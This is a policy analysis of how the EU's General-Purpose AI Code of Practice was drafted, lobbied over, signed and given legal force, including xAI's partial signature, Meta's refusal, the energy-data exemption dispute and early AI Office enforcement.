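Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting process on 2 April, citing a lack of safeguards for the right to information and "the tech industry's overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. Other groups had similar doubts but stayed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that their participation let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might fall further without them.

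Rightsholders protested throughout the drafting. In March 2025, three federations representing over 550,000 writers, translators and journalists declared their "strong opposition" to the third draft in a joint letter to Virkkunen and the AI Board (CEATL, EFJ and EWC, 2025). A few days later, publishers and the film and music industries joined a wider coalition against it (Fortune, 2025). But rightsholders had also objected to the second draft, which had the strictest rules on third-party datasets. In January, News Media Europe and 15 other organisations had warned that it risked presenting a "diluted version" of the Act (News Media Europe, 2025). They were comparing each draft with what they believed the law required, so their protests are weak evidence of how much the text changed between drafts.

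### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

Industry made the opposite complaint. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry commentary on the first draft, objected mainly that lawmakers had already considered and rejected some of the measures, including mandatory third-party assessments. Google also complained about the process, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. However, the participants never voted, so being outnumbered did providers little harm.

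The legal scholar Martin Ebers made a more detailed case in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He argued that a code may clarify the Act's duties but cannot add to them, and that the Commission would exceed its powers if it formally approved a code that did. He gave three examples from the third draft, some stronger than others.

1. **Outside assessment before release.** Ebers is right that Article 55 does not require it. But recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "independent external testing" as something providers may use "as appropriate". Article 56 also asks for codes that cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing risk. The drafters turned an option into a default, which goes further than the Act but develops an idea already in it.
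2. **Checking whether a dataset's collectors followed robots.txt.** This example is weaker. Article 53 requires a policy to "identify and comply with" rightsholders' reservations, and does not limit this to data that the provider collected itself. Asking a supplier how it treated reservations is a plausible way to meet that duty. The drafters later removed the measure anyway.
3. **Preventing output that infringes copyright.** Here Ebers has his best case. The Act's explicit reference to reservations concerns the copying of works for training. He argues that neither the Act nor the 2019 Copyright Directive makes a provider responsible for what other companies' products generate. On the other hand, Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole, which could include output from the model. The drafters kept this measure and made it stricter.

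Ebers also wrote that the process lacked input from the Parliament and oversight from member states. That is overstated, because the drafters met members of the Parliament and the AI Board between drafts, though neither had a veto. In comparing the code with harmonised standards, he assumed that an approved code would carry a presumption of conformity, but the Act gives that presumption only to standards.

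### The closing months

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments that they should not adopt the Code in its current form (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*). It also asked the Commission to pause the AI Act or at least fix the Code's flaws (MLex, *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice*). The mission complained that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" (Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*), the same objection that US companies had been making for months.

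The deadline of 2 May passed a few days after the letter became public, but the letter is not necessarily the reason. Those involved gave different explanations:

- An AI Office official said that the Commission had received requests to keep the consultations open longer, according to Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*.
- CCIA told Haeck that the drafters had lost months to debates about measures outside the Act's scope.
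- In Goethe University's article on Peukert, the main reason is "intensive coordination" between the drafters, the AI Office and other Commission departments, including the one for copyright.

The official's explanation can account for only part of the delay, because participants submitted their last comments at the end of March and the Code came out on 10 July. CCIA's explanation served its argument that the drafters had gone too far. The university's account is the most convincing for the final months, since it reflects the experience of one of the drafters.

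According to the same article, the Commission's influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated". The drafters coordinated every version with the Commission's hierarchy before publishing it, and sometimes received detailed feedback. The Code also needed approval from the Commission and the member states to have legal effect. A company could therefore try to change the text by persuading the Commission rather than the drafters, and a list of provider workshops would not show this. Peukert has also written that the final text already reflected the "red lines" of all the key players, including providers.

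In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (30 June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year, and Amin Oueslati worked on AI governance at The Future Society, a think tank. They gave no source for the claim, though they may have had good contacts.

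At the last plenary, on 3 July, participants learned that provisions on public transparency had been removed on the grounds that the Act provided no legal basis for them. The unsigned industry paper had called such requirements "excessive" months earlier. After the Code was published, Benifei, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament complained that nobody had consulted them on the last-minute removals, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft" (quoted by Andrews).

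This supports the charge of early access, but the lawmakers were also relying on reports, and they wrote of "most providers" rather than a few US companies. Providers may not have been the only outsiders with advance knowledge. Peukert's diary records discussions of the "final version" with the German, Italian and Finnish governments on 25 and 27 June, but none with a company.

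## Who signed the Code, and what legal force does it have?

Companies had to sign the Code and it had to pass the adequacy assessment before it could have legal effect; the drafters could not give it that effect themselves. Both happened between the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 and 2 August, when the duties began to apply.

### From publication to signature

On 18 July the Commission published guidelines on the scope of the duties. Under these, providers could demonstrate compliance by adhering to a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. The Code had not yet received that assessment, but the Commission was already inviting companies to sign in time for a public list on 1 August. Companies therefore had to decide before they knew whether the Code would be found adequate. The signature form allowed them to opt out within a set period.

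Both adequacy assessments, published on 1 August, were positive. A negative result was unlikely because the published text already took account of the Commission's and the providers' positions. On the same day, the Commission announced the first 26 signatories. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among them. Anthropic also signed.

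Google signed the Code with reservations. In its statement, the company said it hoped the Code would give Europeans prompt access to good AI tools, but warned that "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had made much the same complaint about the second draft, so the later cuts had not resolved its objections.

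xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said in a post on X that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. Google and xAI therefore shared an objection to the copyright rules, but only xAI left that chapter out.

The list has since shrunk. In September 2026 the European Commission's official page for the published Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed 21 companies, plus xAI for its one chapter. The Commission gives no reason for the drop. All the companies that Euronews named are still listed, so those that left were probably smaller. Meta is still missing, as are Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

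### What a signature is worth

The Act gives providers three ways to show that they meet their duties:

| Route | What the provider does | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (none exists yet) | Follows the standard | The law presumes that the provider complies |
| The Code | Signs it and keeps its commitments | Evidence of compliance, but not conclusive |
| Other means | Designs its own measures and explains them | The Commission assesses whether they are adequate |

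The difference between the first two routes would matter if the AI Office doubted that a provider had assessed a risk properly. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard, the AI Office would have to overcome the presumption that the provider had complied. If the provider had followed the Code, the AI Office could treat this as good evidence of compliance but would still have to judge the case on its facts.

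The AI Act does not give an approved code the presumption of conformity that a standard carries. EU lawmakers confirmed this in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the Act, writing that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Some commentators, including Martin Ebers, had assumed otherwise.

Signatories mainly gain easier supervision. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they keep their commitments, so they know in advance what it will check. It may also count those commitments in a company's favour when setting a fine. Breaking a commitment is not in itself illegal, since companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, but it would give the AI Office an obvious place to start an investigation.

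The AI Office also chairs a task force for signatories. According to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026), it first met on 30 January 2026, and its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The group discusses guidance, technical developments and research, so these companies still have a regular channel to the AI Office now that the provider workshops are over.

Meta refused to sign the Code, so it is not bound by the Code's specific commitments, but it has the same duties under the Act as companies that signed. A company that does not sign must report its own compliance measures to the AI Office and show that they are adequate, and it may receive more requests for information.

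### One code or three?

xAI's partial signature raised a question that the drafting had left open. If the Code is a single document, a company that signs one chapter arguably does not adhere to it at all, and so could not use it to show compliance with anything. If there are really three codes, companies can pick the ones they like.

There is evidence both for reading the Code as a single document and for reading it as a set of separate chapters. Each chapter refers to "this Code of Practice" in its statement of objectives, and the signature form commits a company to follow the Code rather than a single chapter. But the Commission published the chapters as separate documents and described them as "separately authored". That description was accurate, because no chair was responsible for the whole text, and the groups' chapters had diverged in structure and style by the third draft.

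The only partial signature the Act provides for is in Article 56(7), which lets a provider whose models do not present systemic risk limit itself to the duties that apply to all providers. xAI did the reverse, accepting the chapter for the most capable models but not the two that apply to all providers.

The Commission accepted this. It had already said in its July 2025 guidelines that providers who opt out of a chapter lose the benefits of the Code "in that respect". It applies the rule to xAI in its list of signatories, where it says the company must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. By the same logic, a provider could sign only the Copyright chapter or only the Transparency chapter.

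In practice, the Code works as three codes that companies can sign separately. This disadvantages rightsholders, because a company that dislikes the copyright commitments can leave them out and keep the advantages of signing the rest, although it must still comply with copyright law. A court may never rule on whether partial signing is allowed, because signatories have no reason to challenge a choice that benefits them.

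### What counts as an "approved" code?

A more basic uncertainty was whether the Code had any legal effect at all. The Act requires providers that do not adhere to "an approved code of practice" to show other means of compliance, but it did not make clear what approval was. Article 56(6) originally described two procedures:

- The AI Office and the Board publish an adequacy assessment.
- The Commission adopts an implementing act, a binding decision on which a committee of member states votes, to "approve" the code and give it "general validity within the Union".

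In the summer of 2025 the Code went through only the adequacy assessment. If approval required an implementing act, the 26 companies that had signed the Code could not yet use it to demonstrate compliance.

The wording favoured that stricter reading, because the word "approve" appeared only in the passage on implementing acts. The Commission also seemed to adopt it in its questions and answers on the Code. But in its guidelines of 18 July, the Commission treated a positive assessment as enough.

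The guidelines' argument was stronger. EU data protection law has a similar system, in which a supervisory authority first approves a code of conduct and the Commission can then separately give it general validity. If the AI Act works the same way, each procedure has its own purpose, with the assessment making the code usable for signatories and the implementing act extending its reach.

The Act did not define "general validity", so it is unclear how far its effect would have extended. It might have made the Code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had not signed. In that case, the voluntary Code would have been close to compulsory, and Meta would have had to follow rules it had publicly rejected.

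Lawmakers settled the matter in the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act and wrote in the preamble that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". They also reduced the Board's role, so the Commission now assesses codes itself but must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The year of uncertainty probably did little harm, because the AI Office could not yet enforce the duties.

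### A test case: energy data

The Code and the Act differ on energy reporting. The Act requires technical documentation to include a model's energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider that does not know the figure can base it on the computing resources used. The Code's Transparency chapter, however, contains an exemption for missing energy data.

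Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, had followed the Act through the legislative process. On 29 July 2025, before the Code had any legal effect, he called the exemption a loophole that violated the Act and urged the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). Three days later, the Code passed the assessment with the exemption intact.

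Lagodinsky has a strong case. The Act already provides for estimating the figure when it is unknown. Providers must also record on the same form the computing power used in training, so they should have at least a starting point. A company that rents its computers might reply that it cannot estimate the figure reliably without data from the owner. But the Act allows rough figures, and a rough figure would be more useful to the AI Office than none.

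The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it, and did not respond on the substance. He then complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption made the transparency duties unenforceable, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 October in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*.

The Commission's reply is only partly convincing. Independent experts wrote the Code, and rewriting it after publication would have undermined the promise that they were in charge. But documenting energy use is one of the duties the Code is supposed to cover, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge the Code as a whole without checking parts like this. Commission departments had also commented on the drafts, sometimes in detail, and could have raised the problem earlier.

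European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (case 3162/2025/MIK; Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy and to explain why it believed it could not assess individual elements of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act, which Lagodinsky had suggested as a way to apply the Code uniformly across the EU. The Digital Omnibus made that last question irrelevant before the inquiry ended.

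The European Ombudsman closed the case in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to act, as the title of her *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) indicates. She has no power to order the Commission to change the Code.

A signatory that uses the exemption to leave out the energy figure has kept its commitment under the Code but may still have broken the Act, because a voluntary code cannot change the law. The AI Office could demand the figure, but it has little reason to check for it because it has promised to assess signatories mainly against the Code. Companies that have not signed cannot count on the same leniency.

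### Enforcement, review and a second code

The AI Office's powers to enforce the duties for new models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. For models already on the market when the duties began, the European Commission set the start of enforcement at August 2027.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. He writes that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. The AI Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to meet the obligations covered by its three chapters. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

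In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Safety and Security chapter covers all these subjects, so the answers will be an early test of it.

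In an open letter that Uuk describes in the same issue, The Future Society and two other organisations called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. The drafters are partly responsible for this weakness, since they dropped the performance indicators and let each company set its own risk levels. But even strict indicators would be of little use if the AI Office could not check the figures.

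The Code is due for review at least every two years, which means by the summer of 2027. The Commission had not publicly announced a revision by early December 2026.

The European Commission has, however, used independent drafters again for the code on labelling AI-generated content, and the schedule for signing was just as tight. It asked for signature forms by 27 July 2026 so that it could publish a first list of signatories before the labelling duties applied on 2 August. This time it invited companies that use AI systems to sign, as well as those that develop them, because some of the labelling duties fall on users.
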